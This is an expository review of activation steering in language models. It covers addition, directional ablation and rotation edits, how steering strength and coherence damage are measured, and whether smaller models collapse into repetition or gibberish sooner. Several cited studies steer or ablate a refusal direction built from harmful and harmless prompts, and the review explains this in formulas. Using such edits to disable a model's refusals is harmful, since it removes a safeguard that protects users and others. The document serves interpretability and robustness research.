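# Why smaller language models tolerate activation interventions poorly

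## Activation interventions and how tolerance is measured

An activation intervention edits a language model's internal state while the model produces text. It changes intermediate results only while the researcher applies it, and it leaves the weights, the numbers that training sets, unchanged. Researchers use these edits to switch a model's refusals on or off, give its answers a mood or persona, and test whether an internal pattern causes the behaviour that accompanies it. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the method usually needs less data than fine-tuning and adds little overhead at run time, but that its effect varies from one input to the next and strong edits degrade the text.

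Any model's output turns into loops, fragments or gibberish if the intervention is strong enough. Several research groups, including Vu and Nguyen (2025) in *Angular Steering*, report that small models break down this way under edits that larger ones tolerate. Checking such a report requires determining whether two models received equally large edits and measuring how much harm the edits did, both of which are harder than they sound.

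### Activations, normalization and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of $d$ numbers for each. The number $d$ is the model's width. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

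$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h)).$$

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. An edit at layer 10 stays in the sum, so it is part of the input to every later block. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

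The "Norm" in these formulas matters a good deal for steering. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the open model families in much of this research, all use RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)} \odot g, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}.$$

The division gives every activation the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, and the learned vector $g$ then rescales each entry ($\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication). Doubling an activation's length leaves the block's input unchanged, so only its direction affects the block's output. Length still matters because each block adds its output to the unnormalized stream, and an output of a given size changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

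Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the separate roles of an activation's direction and length in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers that received only the direction detected concepts such as sentiment or toxicity about as well as classifiers that received the whole vector. Classifiers that received only the length did little better than chance, but length did affect how coherent the text remained under strong steering.

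Steering rests on the assumption that a model represents many features (a topic, a tone, an inclination to refuse) as directions in activation space. The usual way to find one is the difference in means. For refusal, Vu and Nguyen ran 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions through a model, recorded the activation at the last token of each, averaged the two sets separately and subtracted:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}.$$

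Whatever the two sets share cancels out, and the remaining difference is the steering vector. The vector also includes any accidental differences between the sets, such as length or subject matter, which is one reason why steering with it can disturb more than the intended behaviour.

### Three edits

Write $\hat v$ for the steering vector scaled to length 1. Activation addition adds a multiple of it, and directional ablation removes whatever component the activation already has along it:

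$$h' = h + \alpha \hat v \quad \text{(addition)}, \qquad h' = h - (\hat v^{\top} h)\,\hat v \quad \text{(ablation)}.$$

Addition has a strength $\alpha$, which can be negative to suppress the behaviour. Ablation has no strength setting.

The third edit, rotation, needs a plane. Vu and Nguyen take $b_1 = \hat v$ as one axis and build a second, perpendicular axis $b_2$ from the way the steering direction shifts between layers. The edit takes out the part of the activation that lies in the plane, $p$, and puts back a vector of the same length at a chosen angle $\theta$:

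$$h' = h - p + \|p\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2), \qquad p = (b_1 b_1^{\top} + b_2 b_2^{\top})\,h.$$

Everything outside the plane stays the same, and so does the total length. A variant turns every activation *by* a fixed angle instead of *to* one. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use this form, with the matrix

$$R = I - (b_1 b_1^{\top} + b_2 b_2^{\top}) + [b_1\; b_2]\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{bmatrix}[b_1\; b_2]^{\top}.$$

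The three edits are closely related. Vu and Nguyen split the activation into a part along $\hat v$ and a perpendicular part $h_\perp$, so the angle between the activation and the steering vector is $\arctan(\|h_\perp\| / (h\cdot\hat v))$. Addition leaves $h_\perp$ unchanged and changes the denominator to $h\cdot\hat v + \alpha$, which shrinks the angle. Ablation sets the denominator to zero, which makes the angle exactly 90 degrees. Once normalization has removed the change in length, both edits are rotations in the plane that contains $h$ and $\hat v$. That plane depends on the activation, whereas the plane in *Angular Steering* is fixed in advance.

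### Relative strength

How big is a push of $\alpha = 50$? That depends on the length of the activation it meets. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, gives typical norms (lengths) of about 100 in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B and about 2,200 in the middle of Qwen3-1.7B. The same 50 units are half an activation in one model and about 2% of one in the other. Pletenev therefore states the push as a fraction of the activation's own norm, as do *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026):

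$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\hat v.$$

The fraction $c$ is the relative strength. If the activation is initially perpendicular to the steering vector, the edited activation is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs $\|h\|$ and $c\|h\|$. The edit therefore turns the activation by $\arctan(c)$, which is always less than 90 degrees, and stretches it by a factor of $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. At $c = 0.1$ the turn is about 6 degrees and the stretch is negligible. At $c = 0.5$ the turn is 27 degrees, and at $c = 1$ it is 45 degrees and the activation is 41% longer than before.

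A value of $c = 1$ is thus a very large edit. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations at the steered layers had norms of 244 to 391, while the average difference between activations for frightening and neutral scenes had a norm of only 33 to 59. The paper uses this difference as its unit of strength, so a strength of 1 there corresponds to roughly $c = 0.14$. Studies that report strength in raw units are even harder to compare. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports that a dose that steers an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model has practically no effect on Gemma-3-4B.

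Relative strength is also a limited measure because it describes one push at one layer. Pletenev steers a single layer with $c$ between 0.1 and 0.8, whereas Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steers every layer with values between 0.005 and 0.05. Small values can still add up to a large edit. In a 28-layer model, 28 pushes of 0.05 total 1.4 activation lengths if the norm stays constant and no later layer counteracts them. Rotation has no equivalent setting, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* points out. Researchers can still measure afterwards how far the activation moved, $\|h'-h\|/\|h\|$, but few do.

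### Effect, tolerance and usable range

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to manipulation, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. As the steering coefficient increased from zero, scores for the intended trait rose, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, except for a few formatting habits, which kept increasing with stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell throughout.

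*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which a concept is a set of tokens. In this model, the probability of the target concept only rises with steering strength, along an S-shaped curve, while the probability of most individual tokens rises, peaks and then falls as a few extreme tokens take over. In a real transformer, the normalized activation also approaches the normalized steering vector as $\alpha$ grows, so in the limit the output no longer depends on the prompt. A judge's score can fall even as the concept's probability rises, because a model that repeats one "evil" word forever assigns a very high probability to evil tokens but does not produce an evil answer. The paper also reports cases in real models where punctuation became the most likely token and the measured concept probability fell away from the predicted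 curve.

The inverted U combines two processes, as the behaviour strengthens while the text loses coherence. Three quantities describe these processes, and the literature often conflates them. The *steering effect* is how much a given edit changes the intended behaviour. *Tolerance* is how strong an edit the model can take before fluency or unrelated abilities decline. The *usable range* is the edit strengths at which the effect is large enough and the damage is still acceptable. The table below gives an invented example with two models. Each cell gives the share of answers that show the behaviour, then the share that are coherent.

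| Relative strength $c$ | Model A: behaviour / coherent | Model B: behaviour / coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% / 98% | 5% / 98% |
| 0.1 | 30% / 97% | 12% / 98% |
| 0.2 | 68% / 91% | 30% / 97% |
| 0.3 | 84% / 82% | 50% / 95% |
| 0.4 | 55% / 48% | 68% / 91% |
| 0.6 | 8% / 5% | 84% / 82% |
| 0.8 | 0% / 0% | 55% / 48% |

A researcher who tests only $c = 0.2$ will conclude that A is easier to steer, while one who tests only $c = 0.6$ will conclude that A is fragile and B steers well. If "usable" means at least 60% behaviour and 80% coherence, the usable strengths among those tested are 0.2 and 0.3 for A, and 0.4 and 0.6 for B. A has the lower tolerance, but only because it responds to a given strength as B does to twice that strength. At the right strength for each model, both reach 84% behaviour with the same loss of coherence. A small model with a more serious weakness would not reach 84%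 with acceptable coherence at any strength.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, draws this distinction with terms from pharmacology. Potency refers to the dose a model needs, and coherent efficacy to whether the output at that dose still makes sense. Pinto compares chat with tool-using agents rather than small models with large ones, but the problem is the same. In all five cases that allowed the comparison, steering looked stronger in the agent setting at one dose and weaker at another. In a further case, an agent built on OLMo-2-7B, collapse corrupted the estimate of the dose needed. The effect was 0.995 at dose 30 and −0.005 at dose 43. A curve fitted through both points implied that the agent needed about 20 units more than the chat model to reach half the effect, whereas the raw data implied that it needed 3.6 units less.

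A sound comparison therefore varies the intervention strength and measures behaviour at a fixed level of damage. *Steer Like the LLM (2026)* searches for the strength at which answers reach a target level of coherence, then measures the behaviour at that strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend a similar method of setting a limit on lost quality and maximizing the behaviour within it.

Tolerance depends on an intervention's direction as well as its strength. At $c = 0.4$ on Qwen3-1.7B, Pletenev found that a push towards positive sentiment left perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) almost unchanged, while a random direction multiplied it by more than 5,000. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which random vectors had little effect and a deception vector raised perplexity from 8 to 276 as its strength tripled. *Behavioral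 Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also concludes that both direction and size matter, partly because one vector was harmless at the same multiplier that made another destroy the text. That comparison is weak evidence, since the destructive vector was also nearly three times as long. Still, a tolerance figure measured with a single direction is a poor guide to a model's tolerance in general.

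### Measuring the damage

Perplexity is the most common measure. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers use it in two ways. Vu and Nguyen generate text with the steered model and score it with the unsteered one. Aparin and Gaintseva measure how well the steered model predicts fixed passages from Wikipedia.

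Measurements on fixed text and on generated text can move in opposite directions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in their simplified model that small edits always do harm on fixed text, and that the harm grows with the square of the edit's strength. Eleven real models showed the same U-shaped curve around zero strength. Pletenev found that steering Qwen3-1.7B towards formal language lowered the perplexity of its generated text to between 0.72 and 0.90 of the normal value, because the output became more generic.

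The worst fault of scoring generated text by perplexity is that repetition scores well, because a loop is easy to predict. At $c = 0.6$ the formal direction gave Qwen3-1.7B a perplexity only 1.15 times the normal level, though one answer in ten had collapsed into strings such as "singular and singularly singular". A different scoring model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave 1.13, so the low score did not come from the model scoring its own text. Jeong found that small models can fail by repetition or by incoherence, with opposite effects on perplexity. When the strength rose tenfold, the perplexity of the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B fell from 60.5 to 19.6 as it repeated single words, while that of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 3B rose from 29 to 1,253 as it lost all coherence. Perplexity would therefore rank the damaged Gemma model above its undamaged state. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) notes that perplexity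 can also penalize original writing merely because it is unusual.

Counting repetition directly fixes part of this problem. Pletenev discards a setting if more than 5% of answers are either empty or so repetitive that fewer than half of their four-word sequences are unique. Dang and Ngo also count repeated four-token sequences, and they compress the text with gzip, since repetitive text shrinks more. Neither test detects gibberish that doesn't repeat.

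Interventions can also make a model drift into another language. When Vu and Nguyen rotated activations, Llama-3.2-3B still refused harmful requests but did so in assorted languages, and Qwen2.5-3B drifted mainly into Chinese, although the prompts were in English. Llama's perplexity stayed fairly close to normal throughout because its refusals were fluent even in the wrong language. Dang and Ngo check for characters from foreign scripts, which detects Chinese in an English answer but would not detect Spanish.

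Benchmark accuracy is the least sensitive of the common measures. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards six personas. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, moved by no more than 0.5% for all personas but one, even at steering strengths where the output was already incoherent according to a judge model's ratings. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer takes only a token or two, while errors in an essay can accumulate over hundreds of tokens. Benchmarks can also exaggerate damage. On a set of arithmetic problems, Vu and Nguyen's Qwen2.5-3B often gave the right answer but was marked wrong because of its format.

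Izawa and colleagues instead have another language model rate coherence from 0 to 100, and they checked its ratings against human ones. This is probably the best single measure at present, though it depends on the judge and its instructions. Much of the older evidence uses perplexity alone, which is the least trustworthy measure, especially for small models that fail by repeating themselves.

### What counts as small

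"Small" has no settled meaning for language models. Jeong applies it to anything from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, and Dang and Ngo set the limit at 7 billion. Here it means roughly under 4 billion, which includes the 1-, 2- and 3-billion-parameter models that appear in most reports of collapse.

Parameter count is also a poor proxy for any single property, because it combines the effects of width, depth and training, which do not always increase together. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has only 28; the 7B model is larger because it is wider. If the 3B model breaks first, having fewer layers cannot be the reason.

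## Evidence that smaller models lose coherence sooner

Most of the direct evidence comes from two papers. Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in six instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Dang and Ngo applied the same rotation, along with other edits, to eight models of 1 to 9 billion. Five models appear in both papers. In both papers, the interventions steer along a direction for declining requests.

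### Coherence under rotation

Vu and Nguyen rotated activations at every token, before every attention block and every MLP, and tested 36 evenly spaced angles around the full circle. The four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, sometimes in languages other than English. Vu and Nguyen suspect that features interfere with one another more in small models.

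The number of edits does not explain why Qwen2.5-3B loses coherence sooner than Qwen2.5-7B. With two edits per layer, the 3B model receives 72 edits and the shallower 7B model receives 56, but Qwen2.5-14B receives 96 across its 48 layers and stays coherent.

They also tested adaptive rotation, a milder version that turns an activation only if it already has a positive component along the steering vector. This kept perplexity closer to normal, and five of the six models held their scores on a set of short benchmarks. The sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, lost accuracy on all of them over about a third of the circle. When the researchers instead steered in a plane spanned by two random directions, the other five models still refused requests much as before, but Qwen2.5-3B behaved erratically and often produced incoherent or irrelevant text.

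The random-plane test is unrelated to any particular behaviour, so failing it suggests general fragility. Of the two 3B models, only Qwen2.5-3B failed, and the paper describes a close examination of the text only for that model. Llama-3.2-3B broke down under full rotation but passed both milder tests. Much of the paper's case for a size effect therefore depends on Qwen2.5-3B.

An appendix lists perplexities for rotation in the fixed plane of *Angular Steering* and in the plane spanned by the activation and the steering vector. The peaks below are the highest perplexities at any rotation angle.

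| Model | Unsteered | Peak, fixed plane | Peak, activation's own plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

In the activation's own plane, peak perplexity falls steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 models, but it nearly doubles from the 3B to the 8B Llama model. Dividing by each model's normal perplexity doesn't produce a consistent size trend either. Llama-3.2-3B shows the smallest relative rise of all six models, a factor of 2.3, while Gemma-2-9B rises by a factor of almost 16, about the same as Qwen2.5-3B. In the fixed plane, the peaks show no visible size trend, and the 14B model has the largest relative rise. These values probably come from adaptive rotation, since the accompanying plots do, so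 they don't contradict the incoherence that the 3B models showed under full rotation. But the ranking of models does change with the plane and the version of the edit.

The perplexities are also a weak basis for comparing models, because the unsteered version of each model scored that model's output. A low perplexity may not indicate coherent text either, since repetitive text also scores low. In the activation's own plane, all six models fell to between 1.2 and 1.6 at some setting. By this measure, steering improved Llama-3.2-3B, whose perplexity averaged 3.7 in that plane against a normal value of 15.0.

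A 7B model that stays coherent at every setting of one rotation is not necessarily robust to other interventions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both stayed coherent throughout the rotation but lost coherence in the persona experiments of Izawa and colleagues. They lost it sooner and more steeply when the edit amplified a persona than when it suppressed one.

### Benchmark accuracy

Dang and Ngo provide the clearer numbers. They gave each model five shortened benchmarks of 100 questions, covering science, general knowledge, common misconceptions, pronoun resolution and grade-school mathematics. These are the mathematics scores:

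| Model | Unsteered | Ablation | Adaptive rotation | Full rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
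| Gemma-2-9B | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

Full rotation reduced the scores of both small Qwen2.5 models to zero and lowered the 7B model's score by 12 points. The effect varied more gradually with size among the Llama models. The 1B model kept 28% of its original mathematics score, the 3B model 58% and the 8B model 75%. They kept similar shares of their average score over all five benchmarks, at 22%, 44% and 74%.

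The rotated Qwen2.5-3B scored 0% on MMLU. A model that had only forgotten the facts would do better, since guessing among the four options would earn about 25%. The scoring program searches the generated text for an answer, and evidently it found none it could use. These scores therefore measure whether a model can still respond to a question at all, which makes them closer to a test of coherence than a test of knowledge.

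Measurements of the generated text support the claim that smaller models lose coherence sooner for Qwen2.5. Averaged over all settings of full rotation, 46% of four-token sequences were repeats in the 1.5B model, 27% in the 3B model and 14% in the 7B model. About 8% of characters in the 1.5B model's answers and 24% in the 3B model's were in foreign scripts, against less than 0.1% for the 7B model. The Llama results follow model size less consistently. Repetition was highest in the 1B model, at 22%, but lower in the 3B model (6%) than in the 8B model (10%), and none of the three produced a noticeable amount of text in foreign scripts.

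Dang and Ngo flag settings at which perplexity exceeds 2.0, and find frequent spikes in the smallest model of each family. However, a single threshold is a doubtful way to compare models, because all six models that Vu and Nguyen measured had perplexity above 2.0 before steering.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

With 100 questions, a score has a standard error of up to 5 points. Qwen2.5 lost 88 points at 3B and 12 at 7B, a difference far too large to be noise. The evidence from Llama is weaker. The 1B model lost 31 points in mathematics and the 8B model lost 21, a difference of 10 points with a standard error of about 8 if the four scores are independent. The smaller model clearly lost a larger *share* of its score, but it started with only 43 points. Share is probably the fairer measure, although a reader who prefers points could reasonably conclude that Llama shows no size effect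 between 1B and 8B.

A more serious problem is that the edits were not equally strong. For each model and method, Dang and Ngo ran the benchmarks at the setting that changed the target behaviour most, so neither the size of the edit nor the level of damage was held constant. The repetition figures partly avoid this problem because they average over the same set of rotations for every model. But the same rotation does not move every model's activations equally far. The distance depends on how much of an activation lies in the steering plane, which neither paper reports.

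Each model also needs its own steering vector, and the way a vector is computed can greatly affect perplexity even within one model. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, a direction computed from the last token of the prompt gave a perplexity of 7.3 at a multiplier of −1, while a direction for the same behaviour computed from the response tokens gave 48.2. If the usual extraction method yields a cleaner vector in one model than in another, the second model will look more fragile than it is.

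Dang and Ngo also list results for activation addition, but these should not count as independent confirmation of the rotation results. In six of the eight models, the two methods have identical scores on all five benchmarks, and two truly different edits would be unlikely to match this closely. The code may implement addition as a particular rotation, which the geometry permits.

### The Gemma-2 exception

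Gemma-2 does not fit the pattern. Full rotation reduced the mathematics score to zero in both the 2B and 9B models, and no other benchmark score in either model exceeded 0.01. The choice of setting does not explain the 9B model's scores. Averaged over the whole circle, 99% of its four-token sequences were repeats, with hardly any variation between settings, and gzip compressed its answers to less than 3% of their length. The 2B model averaged 82% and varied much more, so its output must have been less repetitive at some settings. On this evidence, the larger Gemma is, if anything, less tolerant than the smaller one.

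Under adaptive rotation, the 2B model's mathematics score fell from 0.70 to 0.08 while the 9B model's stayed at 0.93, which is consistent with smaller models losing coherence sooner. But that comparison uses only one setting per model. Across all adaptive rotation settings, repetition averaged 42% in the 2B model and 51% in the 9B model, with standard deviations of 43 and 49 points. Spreads that wide imply that each model was nearly normal at some settings and produced almost nothing but repetition at others. The 9B model may have scored well only because its benchmark setting used a rotation angle at which it stays coherent.

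These results also conflict with the earlier paper. Gemma-2-9B is one of the four models that Vu and Nguyen found coherent throughout, and its perplexity stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 in their fixed plane. The two teams used the same model and nominally the same method. The conflict may come from where the code applies the edit, though this is a guess. Gemma-2 has normalization layers both before and after each block, and Vu and Nguyen edit only at the ones before. Until someone reruns both implementations side by side, Gemma-2 is weak evidence for or against a size effect.

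### Ablation and rotation

Directional ablation only slightly lowered the mathematics scores of the models that collapsed under full rotation. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 0.88 to 0.82, compared with 0.00 under full rotation, and Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.70 to 0.65. The five models under 7B lost between 2 and 6 points, while the three larger models moved by a single point in either direction. These differences are within the noise, though they could reflect a small size effect. Averaged across all five benchmarks, Gemma-2-2B scored slightly higher with ablation than it did unsteered.

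Geometry suggests why ablation is so mild. It moves an activation by $|\hat v^{\top} h|$, the size of the component it removes. Rotation turns the whole in-plane part $p$, and if that part turns through an angle $\delta$, the activation moves by

$$\|h' - h\| = 2\,\|p\|\,\sin(\delta/2).$$

Since $p$ includes the component along $\hat v$, $\|p\|$ is at least as large as $|\hat v^{\top} h|$, so a half turn moves the activation at least twice as far as ablation would. Ablation leaves a token's activation unchanged if it has no component along the steering vector, but full rotation still turns any component it has elsewhere in the plane. Adaptive rotation skips tokens whose activations point away from the steering vector, and in most of the models it does less damage to coherence than one of the other two methods and more than the other.

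A small model's intolerance therefore depends on the edit. Dang and Ngo's own method, a form of rotation that edits only some of the layers, is further evidence. They credit its safety partly to its leaving activation norms unchanged. None of the five small models lost more than 6 points in mathematics under it, and the steering effect did not weaken, so these models do have a usable range, which full rotation exceeds. We can't tell from the published scores whether ablation is safe because it moves activations less or because of where it moves them.

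### Other behaviours and other edits

A fairer test would apply equally strong interventions to models of different sizes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It steers concepts such as care and authority at one layer per model, sets the strength relative to the typical activation norm at that layer, and measures the change in accuracy on the same 2,000 MMLU questions. It tests eleven models, none smaller than 7 billion parameters.

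At a relative strength of 0.4 against the concept, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 2.85 points and the 70B version lost 0.15. Among base models, which have had no instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.20 points and Qwen2.5-14B lost 1.25. The larger model lost less in both pairs. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models are not useful for this comparison, because the 7B, 14B and 32B versions all moved by a quarter of a point or less.

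This modestly supports a size effect and avoids the main fault of the rotation experiments. However, the paper steers each model at the layer where steering works best, which seems to have been layer 3 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and layer 18 in its base version, so the layer edited varies along with model size. The test also measures the probabilities of the four answer letters directly, so it would miss any collapse in longer answers. Finally, the paper leaves out 1B to 3B models, which account for most reports of collapse.

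*Deep Noir* (2026) includes 1B models, but its evidence is hard to use because they scored only 22% to 29% on MMLU before steering. That is roughly what guessing would produce, so they had little accuracy to lose. Steering towards spam lowered scores by 9.5% in a 1B Llama model and 10% in the 7B model Mistral, but given the low starting scores, these similar drops are weak evidence against a size effect. One 1B model gained 8.5% from the spam vector. Steering sentiment changed scores by 4% or less in every model.

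Steering can damage large models too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty. One method lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points at its working strength, while another kept it within about 3 points of normal over the whole range tested. The first method corrects activations that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. In this model, activations for neutral text also fall on that side, so the method steered inputs that needed no correction.

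Models of similar size can react very differently to steering. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), steering every layer at full strength either made Llama-3-8B-Instruct collapse or raised its perplexity by thousands, but had almost no effect on Aya-Expanse-8B. Dividing the steering strength at each layer by the square root of the number of layers eliminated the harm to Llama, and steering then helped slightly.

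*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) steered four models along a direction for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Mistral 7B had the narrowest stable range. Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer than 20% degenerate answers at moderate strengths but failed completely at a strength of 20. Phi-3.5 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a Qwen 2.5 model stayed below 20% at every strength tested. Phi therefore had a wider stable range than Mistral and Llama, which are about twice its size. However, the strengths are in raw units, so Phi's activations may just have larger norms, which would make steering at the same strength relatively weaker.

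Jeong's emotion steering avoids that objection by scaling each push to the activation norm, and it produced the most striking reversal of the size trend. GPT-2, the smallest of the nine models at 124 million parameters, stayed coherent as the strength rose tenfold, with perplexity rising only from 29.8 to 52.1. The perplexity of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two largest models, rose from 14.9 to 1,869.8. The 1.5B Qwen2.5 models also broke down, switching to Chinese words that fitted the emotion, such as a word for "invade" under hostility. Jeong concludes that the outcomes differ by architecture rather than scale.

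The comparison is uneven because the pushes add up over the layers. With 12 layers to Llama's 28, GPT-2 received less than half the total push at the same strength. But depth cannot be the whole explanation either. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and Jeong counts it among the models that stayed coherent and recommends its instruction-tuned version as the best compromise between steering effect and text quality. Yet Dang and Ngo reduced the same model to almost pure repetition by rotating its activations.

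## Whether larger models are easier or harder to steer

Some small models collapse under a rotation that larger models in the same family survive. This may simply be because small models react more strongly to any edit. If so, a given edit should also change their behaviour more, and steering should become harder as models grow. Some studies report this pattern and others report the reverse. The study that controls the size of the edit most tightly finds no clear trend.

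### A falling effect in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each test question combined a harmful request, such as help with stealing money, with two possible answers, one refusing and one complying. The researchers computed a refusal vector at every layer, added or subtracted it at every token position of one layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's choice of answer shifted. The largest shift at any layer became smaller as the models grew. They summarized the decline with an exponential curve in which $x$ is the parameter count in billions:

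$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}.$$

The curve gives a peak effect of about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model.

The close fit is not evidence for an exponential law, because the curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three points. Any three falling values lie exactly on some curve of this form if the fall per billion parameters is steeper from 7B to 13B than from 13B to 70B, so testing the formula would require a fourth model.

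The formula also fails at the model sizes where most reports of collapse come from. For a 1B model it gives a change in probability of 1.66, which is impossible because a probability cannot change by more than 1. By 70B the exponential term is nearly zero, so the constant 0.081 is just the 70B model's own result. About 92% of the total decline on the curve lies between 7B and 13B, so the trend is largely a difference between two models.

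That difference could have causes other than size. The team scaled each averaged vector to the average length of the differences that went into it, not to the activation norm, so the interventions may have differed in strength relative to each model's activations. Subtracting the refusal vector also worked better than adding it at all three sizes, and Ali and colleagues suspect that safety training had already brought refusal close to its maximum. If the larger models started closer to that maximum, their refusal had less room to increase.

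The experiment did not measure coherence, and the team left monitoring for lost capabilities to future work. A model that would write gibberish can still assign a higher probability to one of two answers, so these results measure only the steering effect. They do not show whether larger models tolerate steering better than smaller ones, worse, or equally well.

### A rising effect in Pythia

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reports that steering has a larger effect in larger Pythia models. EleutherAI, a research group, trained all the Pythia models on the same data in the same order, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size than in most model families. The test used 23 pairs of one-word answers, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold. For each pair, Billa computed a difference-in-means vector, added it to the model's activations on prompts whose answer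 was the other word, and measured how much the target word's probability rose.

Billa mainly wants to predict which concepts will respond to steering. The predictor is the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to convert an earlier layer's activation into token probabilities and checks which token is most probable. Billa classes a concept as steerable if, at the best layer, the correct word ranks first for more than 10% of prompts.

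| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts classed as steerable, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

In the Pythia models, the number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9 and levels off at 2.8B. A concept counts as steerable here if it passes a logit lens threshold, which predicts that steering will work but does not show that it did. In Gemma-2-2B, even and odd numbers passed the threshold easily, at 26.5%, yet steering raised the target probability by only 0.006. Logit lens results also depend on what the model knows. On prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered wrongly, the logit lens found the correct word at most 17% of the time, compared with 47% to 95%, depending on the topic, on those it answered correctly. Larger Pythia models may pass the threshold for more concepts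 mainly because they answer more of the questions correctly.

The measured effect is weaker evidence for a size trend. It more than triples from 160M to 6.9B parameters, but all of that increase happens between 160M and 410M. From 410M to 6.9B, a 17-fold increase in size, the effect dips and recovers without exceeding its value at 410M. Overall, steering worked poorly in the smallest Pythia model and about equally well in the other four.

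Billa used raw vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, their lengths ranged from 2.4 to 149 across concepts, and the longer ones disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts far more (a rank correlation of 0.96). Billa does not report this disturbance for the different Pythia sizes, so a larger steering effect in one of them could have come with more disturbance to unrelated predictions.

In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) find that newer and larger models are more steerable across hundreds of concepts. Their method, described in an earlier version of the work, *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), adds a vector of length 1 at every layer, multiplied by a coefficient that they set separately for each concept and model. This is better than using a single fixed coefficient, because a model with long activation vectors can receive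 a proportionately longer steering vector. However, newer models may be more steerable because of their training rather than their size.

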